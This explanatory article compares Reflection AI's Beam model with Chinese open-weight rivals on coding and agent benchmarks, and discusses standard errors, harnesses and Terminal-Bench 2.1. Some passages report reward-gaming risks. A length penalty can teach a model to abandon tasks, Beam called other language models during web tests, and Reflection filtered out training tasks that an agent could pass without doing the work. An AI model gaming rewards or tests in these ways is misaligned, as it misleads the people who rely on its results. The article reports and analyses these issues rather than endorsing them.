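# Reflection AI's Beam: its benchmark scores compared with Chinese open-weight models

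## Beam and the scores Reflection published

Beam is a large language model and the first open-weight model from the US company Reflection AI. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers, set during training, that determine what it writes) and run it on their own machines. Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and published the weights on 16 October. The announcement came with a scorecard containing a table and charts of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The table compares Beam with seven other models, five of them Chinese.

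*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) described Beam as an attempt to win over the many US companies that already use Chinese open models because they cost less. Reflection's scorecard, which compares Beam with those models, was the first public evidence of what such a company would gain or lose by switching. Beam scores about the same as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, on coding and agent work. It trails the other four Chinese models in 23 of the 24 coding and tool-use results that Reflection listed.

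### The company and the model

Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, and the chipmaker Nvidia backs it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that the company is based in New York and has deals with several US government agencies. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion, and it has a further $1 billion agreement with the cloud company Nebius.

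Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them, called the active parameters, for each token (a unit of text, often part of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its parameters are divided into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. All 501 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, so Beam needs a large machine, but it does about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model.

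Reflection says that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with three to four times less inference compute, which is the computation a trained model performs to produce its answers. Inference compute grows with both the model's active parameters and the number of tokens it writes.

*Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (Park, 2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, gives the fullest description of Beam's design. The model has 52 layers. To reduce computation on long documents, some layers use only nearby earlier text, while others use all earlier text. Beam accepts up to a million tokens of text at once, but not images or audio.

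Reflection first pretrained Beam to predict the next token of existing text, using 23.8 trillion tokens and 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for just under four weeks. A middle stage increased the amount of text Beam could use at once to a million tokens. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, using about 10,500 GB300s. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Beam made more than 100 million attempts across nearly a million training environments, and Reflection says that scores were still rising when the run stopped (Pogorelec, 2026, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*).

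Much of the practice was agent work, in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. The model depends on a harness, the software that gives it the task and tools and runs its commands. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, isolated environments where Beam could run code, though Marshall notes that this figure also includes evaluations and experiments.

During reinforcement learning, Reflection also penalised Beam for unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Marshall that the penalty is hard to get right. If a team applies it naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up is the easiest way to be brief. He said Reflection dealt with this by using a very large amount of reinforcement learning, enough for the model to learn to solve the task and stay brief at the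 same time. Antonoglou also said that Beam sacrifices nothing for its brevity. That is a strong claim, given that Beam has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before answering and trades length against performance.

Beam's browsing scores rose during a phase of reinforcement learning that included no browsing tasks, Pogorelec reports. Some of what Beam learned from other tasks evidently carried over, so its results on search tests need not reflect direct practice on search. When given web access, Beam also began to query other language models and to call text-recognition services to read documents. If a test harness allows web access, part of Beam's answer may therefore come from another model, which could affect its score.

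### The release

When Reflection published the scorecard, Beam was still in final evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Only a select group from a waitlist could use it, so for eleven days hardly anyone outside Reflection could check the scores.

Reflection then published the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including in commercial products. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a standard edition and several compressed ones, which store each parameter with less precision so that they need less hardware, with some loss of quality. The scores from 5 October may not hold for the compressed editions. Reflection also released code for further training and a small "drafter" model that proposes text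 for Beam to check, a common way to speed up output.

The scorecard omits Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters with 42 billion active, only because of timing. Meta released the model on 15 October and calls it the most capable US open-weight model to date. Its licence is more restrictive than Beam's, since a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model. Marshall writes that, by each company's own figures, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

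### The rivals in the table

The five Chinese models differ a good deal in size and age, which affects how impressive a gap in scores is.

- GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives its release date as 16 June 2026 and classes its weights as open without restriction; Reflection counts it among the open models larger than Beam.
- GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Z.ai delayed the release of its weights because of cybersecurity risk, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*: on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4 percent against 24.4 for GLM-5.2.
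- Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, which unveiled it on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, between five and six times as many as Beam, and it handles images as well as text, as DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes.
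- Qwen3.8-Max is Alibaba's large model, with 2.4 trillion parameters according to a forum thread that Park links to. Reflection groups it with the open models.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes from DeepSeek. Park puts it at a similar size to Beam, which makes it the nearest thing in the table to a like-for-like rival.

The remaining two are American. Nemotron 3 Ultra is from Nvidia, and Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, according to another thread that Park links to.

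Qwen3.8-Max's status as a downloadable model needs checking before anyone relies on it. The evidence is Reflection's description of it as open, and a competitor's label is weak support for a claim about licensing. Artificial Analysis' *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*, a benchmarking firm's comparison of open-weight models, includes the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. But according to Epoch AI, Alibaba offered the preceding Max model, Qwen3.7-Max, only through an API, an online service that gives users access to a model but not its weights.

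If the weights for GLM-5.3 were still unpublished on 5 October, a company that wanted to run a GLM model on its own hardware had to use GLM-5.2, so Reflection had a decent reason to treat the older model as the one to match. GLM-5.3 scores far higher, and it is the relevant model for a company content to use Z.ai's hosted service.

### The scorecard

Reflection split its table into four tabs, only one of which is visible at first. The table below combines the coding tab with the tool use and search tab, using Park's copy. A dash means Reflection gave no score. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

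| Benchmark | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 86.6 | 90.6 | 63.8 | 56.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | – | – | – | – | – | 77.6 | 70.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro v1 | 65.5 | 62.1 | – | – | 67.7 | – | 54.3 | 46.4 |
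| SWE-bench Pro v2-Hard | 77.2 | – | 84.3 | 88.2 | – | – | 56.9 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 78.0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 67.7 |
| SWE Atlas Codebase QnA | 34.6 | – | 61.0 | 68.0 | – | – | – | – |
| AutomationBench (public) | 37.0 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 39.8 | 54.8 | – | – |
| MCP Atlas | 78.7 | 77.8 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 84.5 | – | 76.0 | 63.1 |
| tau3 banking | 38.0 | 37.1 | – | 37.1 | 55.2 | – | 25.0 | 22.6 |
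| BrowseComp | 77.4 | – | – | 91.2 | – | – | 77.1 | 44.4 |
| DeepSearchQA | 80.1 | – | – | 95.0 | – | – | – | – |

DeepSWE contains long software engineering tasks, and in the SWE-bench tests, a model repairs public code. The last five rows cover tool use and search. Reflection says context management was on for BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, meaning that software trims or condenses the model's working history so that a long search does not overflow the context window.

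A third tab holds the reasoning tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, two sets of hard academic questions, and CritPt, a set of physics research problems. The section on science and knowledge questions covers these tests. Park's count across all four tabs shows Beam behind GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max wherever they have a score. Beam also trails Kimi K3 in every comparison except tau3 banking, so Kimi K3 must be ahead on every reasoning test for which Reflection listed its result. Beam trails DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in seven of nine comparisons, including all three given above, so both of Beam's wins are in the other two tabs.

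The comparison is limited because 40 of the 84 cells for rival models in the table above are empty. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only row with a score for all eight models, and Beam is sixth in it. Beam's highest score is 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified, but that row has no scores for Chinese models, only for two American models, both of which Beam beats. The 80.9 isn't comparable with GLM-5.2's 81.0, which is a Terminal-Bench score. SWE-bench Pro appears in two versions, and both models with results on each score higher on the "Hard" version. GLM-5.2 has a score only on the first version and GLM-5.3 only on the second, so these rows don't measure the gap between them.

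The SWE Atlas Codebase QnA row looks wrong. It lists 61.0 for GLM-5.3 and 68.0 for Kimi K3, the same scores they have on DeepSWE v1.1. This could be a coincidence, but it is more likely a copying error, either in Reflection's table or in Park's copy of it. Beam's apparent 33.4-point deficit to Kimi K3 in that row is not reliable evidence until someone confirms the scores.

Accounts of where the rivals' scores come from also conflict. Constantin attributes all the scores to Reflection, while Pogorelec writes that the rivals' scores came from two outside sources, Artificial Analysis and DataCurve. Park notes that Reflection named those two sources in the caption to its efficiency chart but named none for the table, which probably explains the difference. The one exception in the table is the AA Omniscience row, which Reflection marked as its own measurement. A rival's score in the table could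 therefore come from an outside tester or from the rival's developer, possibly with a different harness or effort setting from the one Reflection used for Beam.

### Reflection's summary and its choice of rivals

Reflection describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks and as approaching Qwen3.8-Max. It concedes that Kimi K3 remains ahead on raw capability and presents efficiency as Beam's advantage.

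The first part of the claim holds up. Beam and GLM-5.2 share six rows in the table above, and Beam leads in five, though three of those leads are under a point. Its only clear lead is on AutomationBench, at 10.8 points. Describing Beam as "approaching" Qwen3.8-Max is more generous. Beam trails by 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro v1 and 2.8 on AutomationBench, but by about 6.5 on both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and by 17.2 on tau3 banking. The concession about Kimi K3 is clearly right.

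The summary leaves out GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.3 scores 7.2 points above GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench, 17 on DeepSWE and 22 on AutomationBench, so a model level with GLM-5.2 is well behind what Z.ai offered by October. The DeepSeek omission seems more serious. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are several times larger than Beam, and a buyer might accept lower scores for a model that is easier to run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is roughly in Beam's size class, yet it scores 10.5 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 29.8 points higher on DeepSWE.

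Reflection included these scores in its table, in the tab that opens first. But it bases its efficiency argument on a chart that plots scores against the number of tokens each model generates, and that chart covers a different set of models. According to Marshall, it includes GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer, an earlier and smaller open model from Meta that is not in the table. It leaves out Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which take the top three places in each of the three rows above where all five Chinese models have a score.

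The chart omits Beam's strongest competitors, perhaps because each point needs a token count as well as a score and Reflection lacked token counts for some models. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and cited an early remark by Artificial Analysis that Beam looked set to be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. That remark is about open models in general, so it does not supply the missing comparison with DeepSeek, whose higher scores might justify using more tokens.

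## When a difference between two scores counts

Three of Beam's five leads over GLM-5.2 in Reflection's table are smaller than one point. Whether a lead that small is meaningful depends on how much the two scores would change on other tasks of the same kind, and on whether both models were tested under the same conditions. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of the change, but the conditions are harder to judge because developers often don't report them.

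### The standard error

A benchmark is a sample of tasks. Its makers could have picked others just as hard, and a model that solves 80 of these 100 might have solved 77 or 84 of those. The standard error is the typical size of that movement. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and for the difference between two models that solve shares p₁ and p₂, it is

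√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If, for example, one model scores 82 and another 80 on 100 tasks, their standard errors are √(0.82 × 0.18/100), or 3.8 points, and √(0.80 × 0.20/100), or 4.0 points. The standard error of the difference is 5.5 points, so the two-point lead is about a third of one standard error. Two equally good models would score at least two points apart in more than three out of four such comparisons. By a common convention, a difference counts once it exceeds two standard errors, which is 11 points here, because chance alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty.

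The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. A two-point lead at these scores would need about 3,100 tasks to count, and agent benchmarks usually have far fewer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists 731 tasks for the first version of SWE-bench Pro and 51 for the "Hard" subset of the second. At a score of 80, the standard error is 1.5 points with 731 tasks and 5.6 with 51.

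The formula assumes that each task is either passed or failed. If a benchmark gives partial credit, the formula tends to overstate the error. It doesn't apply to the AA-Omniscience index, which combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into a score that isn't the share of tasks passed.

### Repeated attempts and paired tasks

A model's result on a single task also varies between attempts, because the model picks each token partly at random. The company InstaLILY found that 26% of task verdicts flipped between attempts by the same agent at the same settings, without any infrastructure failure. Averaging several runs of each task removes much of this variation, but not the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

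Suppose the model that scored 80 always solves 70 of the 100 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the last 10. With one attempt per task, the standard error of its score is 4.0 points. Five attempts per task reduce it to 3.5, and more attempts can't reduce it below 3.3. Repetition would help more if the model solved more of the tasks about half the time.

Outside testers tend to run small benchmarks several times and large ones once. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists five attempts at each of the 40 problems in a hard subset of the physics test CritPt, three at each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and one at each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience.

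Pairing the results task by task narrows the error in a different way. If both models took the same test, an unlucky draw of hard tasks hurts both, and much of that bad luck cancels out of the difference. Say the models with 82 and 80 both solve 76 of the tasks, the higher scorer alone solves 6, the lower scorer alone solves 4, and neither solves the other 14. Only the ten disagreements affect the gap. If b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one of the models solves, the standard error is

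√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

which comes to 3.2 points here instead of 5.5. The lead still doesn't count. Six against four is an ordinary result for ten coin tosses.

Pairing requires a record of which tasks each model solved, but published tables usually give only one percentage per model. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* is an exception. It came with records of every trial behind its published scores, on benchmarks that include Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, but a reader can pair Laguna only with a model whose tester has released the same kind of record. For Reflection's tables, a reader has to use the unpaired formula, which usually overstates the error, so a gap that fails the test may still be real.

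Many small differences in the same direction can also count, even when no single one does. Reflection tested two compressed editions of Beam against the original on 22 benchmarks. The 8-bit edition scored higher on 9 and lower on 11, which looks like noise. The 4-bit edition trailed by 0.45 points on average, but it scored lower on 16 and higher on 4. Two equally good editions would split the benchmarks that unevenly only about one time in a hundred, so the small loss is probably real.

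### How far Beam's own scores have moved

The *Beam Model Technical Report* has fresh scores for Beam on all twelve coding, tool-use and search tests from the October table. Eleven of them changed, and the average change across the twelve was 1.1 points. The largest was 2.8, on SWE Atlas Codebase QnA. These are the six tests on which GLM-5.2 also has a score:

| Benchmark | Beam, October | Beam, November | GLM-5.2, both tables |
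|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 44.4 | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro v1 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 62.1 |
| AutomationBench (public) | 37.0 | 39.3 | 26.2 |
| MCP Atlas | 78.7 | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| tau3 banking | 38.0 | 36.1 | 37.1 |

Beam led GLM-5.2 on five of the six benchmarks in October and on three in November. Its only lead over Kimi K3, on tau3 banking, was also gone by November. Reflection attributes shifts of one or two points on long agent tests to random sampling, since a few key tasks can change the whole score. Beam was still in final evaluation on 5 October, so late changes to the model may also explain some of the shifts.

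When Reflection compared four ways of compressing Beam to 4-bit numbers, individual benchmark scores varied by up to 3.2 points with no clear pattern. Single benchmark runs could not separate the methods, so Reflection measured how much each one changed the model's token probabilities over 2.1 million tokens of agent work. This measure could separate them, and Reflection chose the method whose probabilities stayed closest to the original model's.

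### The harness

None of the formulas account for differences in how two models were tested. For agents, the largest difference is often the harness, which supplies the tools and controls how command results are presented to the model and what happens when its working history grows too long.

Reflection trained Beam on its own harness, Mirror CLI. That is the most likely harness for the coding and command-line tests too, but the evaluation chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't name the one used. For the two web-search tests, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, Reflection used a harness of its own that discards history when it grows too long and prompts the model to answer before it runs out of turns. If the coding scores did come from Mirror CLI, Beam was tested with the tools it was trained on, and a company that uses it with another harness may get lower scores.

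*Agentic Harness Engineering* shows how much a change of harness can affect a score. It describes a system that rewrites a coding agent's harness over several rounds, checking each edit against the next round's results. Ten rounds raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, while Codex-CLI, a harness designed by people, reached 71.9%. The 7.3-point gain is larger than any gap between Beam and GLM-5.2 on the coding tests. An ordinary change of harness would probably have a smaller effect, because this system kept adjusting in response to results. The starting harness and Codex-CLI were only 2.2 points apart.

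An unsuitable harness can lower scores much more. Reflection also compared Beam's base model, the version before reinforcement learning, with three other base models, using an internal harness in which the model writes its commands as plain text. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra could not work in that format, so they have no scores on the four agent tests. MiMo-V2.5-Pro could, but it scored only 6.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 35.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which its developer measured using a different procedure. Beam's base model dropped much less, from 49.2 on Verified to 32.1 on Multilingual and 28.4 on Pro, so the harness probably explains some of MiMo's poor results. Finished models presumably cope better with unfamiliar tools.

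For some tests, Artificial Analysis instead runs every model on one shared harness. Its *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, uses Stirrup, its own open-source harness. Sharing a harness removes one source of difference between scores, though it can still suit some models better than others. Scores from a similar harness are the most useful to a buyer who already has one.

### Effort, limits and attempts

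Reflection ran all its evaluations of Beam at an effort setting of 512, the highest in its chart of DeepSWE results, where the lowest is 64. During training, each setting had its own token budget, and the length penalty applied only to tokens beyond it. By the later stages of training, higher settings used more tokens on DeepSWE and scored better. Beam's published scores therefore come from the charted setting that uses the most tokens, and any claim about its efficiency has to use token counts from the same setting.

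Reflection's tables don't give the rivals' effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) prints the setting beside each name in its October ranking, as in "GLM-5.3 (max)". The ranking also lists "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017", where "1017" appears to mark a version from 17 October. If so, that entry's score is for a later model than the one in Reflection's October table.

Limits on time and tokens can also affect scores, since an agent that runs out of either fails a task it might have finished. Epoch AI gives a full statement of its test conditions for MirrorCode, a programming benchmark unrelated to Mirror CLI. It allows each model three attempts per task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. It sets reasoning effort to high where the model's interface permits and blocks internet access. Reflection's evaluation chapter gives neither a time limit nor a number of attempts for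 the coding tests.

The way a tester counts repeated attempts can change a score more than any of this. The invented model above, with its 70 certain tasks and 20 toss-ups, averages 80 over single attempts (pass@1). If one success in three attempts is enough (pass@3), it scores about 87.5. If all three must succeed, it scores about 72.5. The leading model's 64% score on VIALS-AA matches the 103 of 161 tasks it answered correctly all three times. Artificial Analysis found that models with similar pass@3 rates on that test differed mainly in consistency. Comparing one model's pass@3 score with another's pass@1 score would show a gap even if the two models performed equally well.

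### Where the rivals' scores came from

Reflection supplied Beam's scores on the October scorecard. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis posted on the day the scorecard appeared that it had access to Beam and was still testing it.

The origin of the other scores is less clear. Pogorelec credited too many of them to Artificial Analysis and DataCurve. Artificial Analysis lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 and tau3 banking among its current and retired tests, but not DeepSWE, MCP Atlas, BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA or any version of SWE-bench. Its AutomationBench results come from private tasks, while Reflection's table uses the public ones. So Artificial Analysis could have supplied at most two of the twelve coding and tool-use rows.

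The *Beam Model Technical Report* credits Artificial Analysis with the evaluation used for CritPt but gives no source for the rivals' other scores. For the base models, by contrast, a symbol marks every figure taken from a developer's own report. In the tables for the finished models, a dash means that a result "was not reported", which suggests that Reflection collected the rivals' scores from published results. All 44 of the rivals' coding and tool-use scores are identical in October and November, while nearly all of Beam's changed, so Reflection evidently did not rerun the other models.

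Most of the rivals' scores therefore probably came from their developers, with some from outside testers. Marshall likewise attributes the Terminal-Bench comparison to "each company's own published scores". Developers have an incentive to choose a harness and an effort setting that suit their model, and Reflection could do the same for Beam. This makes the comparison less lopsided than if Reflection had tested every model on Mirror CLI, but each row has its own unstated test conditions.

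Copying can also introduce mistakes, but the suspicious SWE Atlas Codebase QnA scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also appear in the November tables, so they did not come from Park's copy. If they are wrong, Reflection or its source made the mistake, and Beam's deficit on that test still cannot be used.

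## Terminal-Bench 2.1: work on a command line

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only test in Reflection's table with a score for all eight models. An agent carries out its 89 tasks by typing commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. Beam scored 80.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 81.0, which is effectively a tie. The other four Chinese models scored between 86.6 and 90.6. Beam is probably weaker than most of those four at command-line work, but how much weaker is uncertain, because changes in test conditions can move a score on this benchmark by more than 10 points.

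### One task from start to finish

Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated Linux system with the files and software the agent needs), a reference solution, a test script, and limits on time, memory and processors. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, reproduces one of the instructions on its results page, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The agent gets a folder of Yelp reviews and must train a text classifier on them with fastText, a small open-source program. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and correctly classify at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews.

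Vals AI ran its tests with Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's maintainers. Terminus runs outside the container and connects through tmux, a program that lets other software type into a terminal and read the screen (Terminal-Bench, 2025). The model replies with commands in a fixed format. Terminus types them in and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step.

A sensible agent would start by listing the folder and printing a few reviews to see how the files store the text and ratings. It would convert the reviews to the format fastText expects, set some aside for checking, and train a first classifier. The size limit makes the task difficult. A classifier that uses pairs of words as well as single words is usually more accurate, but with fastText's default settings its file grows to about 800 megabytes. The agent has to shrink the file and then check that the accuracy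 hasn't dropped too far. That may take several rounds of training, each of which uses up some of the time limit.

When the agent stops, the test script checks only the result, not how the agent got there. There is no partial credit, so a very accurate classifier of 151 megabytes scores zero. An agent that never checks its file size can therefore fail even if it uses fastText well.

The other tasks range from model training to system administration. Epoch AI quotes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent fits two peaks in a spectrum of graphene and writes their parameters to a file.

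### What version 2.1 repaired

Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computing research, lead the Terminal-Bench project, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The first version appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks, and version 2.0 followed in November 2025 with 89. Version 2.1 came out on 6 May 2026 with the same number of tasks, 28 of which the maintainers had repaired.

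In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they found the faults in version 2.0. That version had gone through human review and attempts to cheat the tests before its release, yet within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports. The team had AI agents collect these reports and the records of earlier runs, label the faults and propose fixes. It also reran the reference solutions, and human maintainers made the final decisions.

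In 57% of the 28 faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests didn't match. One database task, for example, failed any agent that changed a single byte of the database file, although the instructions didn't forbid it. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the limits on time or memory were too tight for a correct solution to finish reliably. Some tasks had more than one fault.

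The repairs raised some scores much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Anthropic's Claude Code harness but only 0.9 in Terminus 2, so adding a fixed amount to a version 2.0 score won't convert it into a 2.1 score. The ranking changed less, and none of 19 agents moved by more than three places.

Z.ai had published its own corrected version of the benchmark, and Terminal-Bench (2026) credits that work with contributing to 11 of the 28 repairs. Z.ai therefore knows these tasks unusually well, but the repairs should help any agent that solves a task as written, so they don't obviously favour Z.ai's GLM models.

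### The size of Beam's deficit

Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points. The table below gives each rival's lead over Beam in points, tasks and standard errors, treating the scores as independent single attempts. The last column gives the scores Vals AI measured in Terminus 2.

| Model | Score in Reflection's table | Lead over Beam, points | Lead in tasks | Lead in standard errors | Vals AI's score |
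|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 80.1 | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 67.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 74.5 |

GLM-5.2's lead is less than one task, which is negligible. Only DeepSeek's lead reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors, and it does so narrowly.

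This arithmetic is somewhat too cautious, because Beam's score can't come from a single attempt at each of the 89 tasks. Solving 71 gives 79.8 and solving 72 gives 80.9, so Reflection must have averaged several attempts, unless it left some tasks out. The same reasoning applies to the scores of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard uses five attempts per task and gives margins of error of 2.0 to 2.9 points. These look too narrow to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so they presumably cover only variation between attempts. If Reflection's scores have similar margins, Kimi K3 would very likely beat Beam again on the same 89 tasks under the same conditions. It's less certain that Kimi K3 would win on 89 new tasks of the same kind. The standard errors in the table measure this second kind of uncertainty.

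All four large leads depend on the same Beam score, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. If these tasks happen to suit Beam badly, every gap is too wide by the same amount. On average, the four models are 8.3 points ahead of Beam, or about 1.8 standard errors, which is only slightly stronger evidence than Kimi K3's lead alone. Even a hundred more rivals with the same average lead wouldn't raise that figure above 2.0 standard errors, because Beam's standard error of 4.2 points would remain.

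Task-by-task results would help more, but Reflection hasn't published them. Suppose Kimi K3 solved seven more tasks than Beam. If it solved nine that Beam didn't, and Beam solved two that it didn't, its lead would be 2.2 standard errors. If those counts were twelve and five, the lead would be 1.7 standard errors.

### The harness and the time limit

Z.ai also reported 81.0 for GLM-5.2, according to Beam AI, a software company unrelated to Reflection's model. Reflection evidently used Z.ai's figure, and it probably used the developers' figures for the other Chinese models too.

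Scores from developers can be much higher than scores from other testers. The Z.ai table that Beam AI cites lists 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On the official leaderboard, where the maintainers ran the evaluations, the same model scored 78.9 in Claude Code and 74.6 in Terminus 2. Vals AI measured 71.9 in Terminus 2, about 13 points below the Z.ai figure for the same version of the test.

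All five Chinese models also scored lower in Vals AI's tests than in Reflection's table. Kimi K3 scored 7.4 points lower and Qwen3.8-Max 19.2 points lower, which put Qwen3.8-Max slightly behind GLM-5.2. In Reflection's table, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have higher scores than any result listed by Vals AI or Snorkel AI, where the best proprietary models reach 87.6 and 87.4. The developers probably used more favourable conditions than Vals AI and Snorkel AI did.

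Vals AI has not scored Beam. Its last results on this test date from 1 October, four days before Reflection published its scorecard. Reflection's 80.1 for Beam is not comparable with Vals AI's 80.9 for Kimi K3, because Beam would probably lose points in Vals AI's testing, as Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra also did.

Time limits may explain much of the difference, because a model in a slower harness often runs out of time on tasks it could otherwise complete. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time, and for some harnesses the share was about 68%. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two harnesses differed by 20 points at the standard limit, but the gap closed when the team allowed more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, extra time cut the gap from 30 points to 5.

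A strict time limit would presumably hurt Beam less than a rival that writes more tokens per task, although the high effort setting in Reflection's tests makes Beam write more than usual. Speed also depends on the hardware and on which edition of Beam is used. In one of Reflection's speed tests, with eight simultaneous requests on eight chips, the uncompressed edition wrote 126 tokens per second for each user and the 4-bit edition wrote 199. On a timed test, the faster edition could finish some tasks that the slower one couldn't, even if it were slightly less capable.

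Running every model in the same harness only partly solves the problem. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports results for four models in four harnesses on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Averaged over four attempts, a MiniMax model scored 18.0 points higher in one harness than in another. The best harness also varied by model.

The evidence that Beam really trails a Chinese model is strongest for Kimi K3. Even in the harness that lowered its score, Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Reflection reported for Beam under conditions Reflection chose. Vals AI's results also allow a rough guess at how Beam would compare in Terminus 2. If Beam is about level with GLM-5.2, it would trail Kimi K3 by about 13 points, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 7 and GLM-5.3 by 4, and it would be level with Qwen3.8-Max. This guess could easily be wrong, since Beam might do much better or worse in Terminus 2 than GLM-5.2 does.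 But it suggests that Reflection's table may overstate Qwen3.8-Max's advantage in particular.

### Practice on similar tasks

Reflection trained Beam extensively on command-line tasks from outside vendors and from its own automated pipeline. All of them use the format of Harbor, the framework that the benchmark's maintainers released alongside Terminal-Bench 2.0. Like the benchmark's tasks, each therefore has an instruction, a container and a script that checks the result. In one training task, the agent has to merge two branches of a code repository, keep the changes from both, and leave the project's own tests passing.

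According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection kept each of these tasks only if its reference solution passed five times out of five and a script that did nothing failed five times out of five. Reflection then had an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and removed every task where the agent succeeded. This filtering matters for the benchmark score because a model that learns to exploit weak checks in training may stop doing tasks properly.

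Practice of this kind is legitimate, but training on the benchmark's own tasks would be contamination. To prevent it, Reflection split its training tasks and evaluations into overlapping seven-character sequences and compared them. It excluded a training task if the sequences it shared with an evaluation text made up at least 80% of all the distinct sequences in the two texts. This catches copies with small edits but can miss reworded or translated tasks, and Reflection calls the method imperfect. Other developers face the same problem because the benchmark's tasks are public, and it's hard to say whose score benefits most from any contamination.

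### How much room the test leaves

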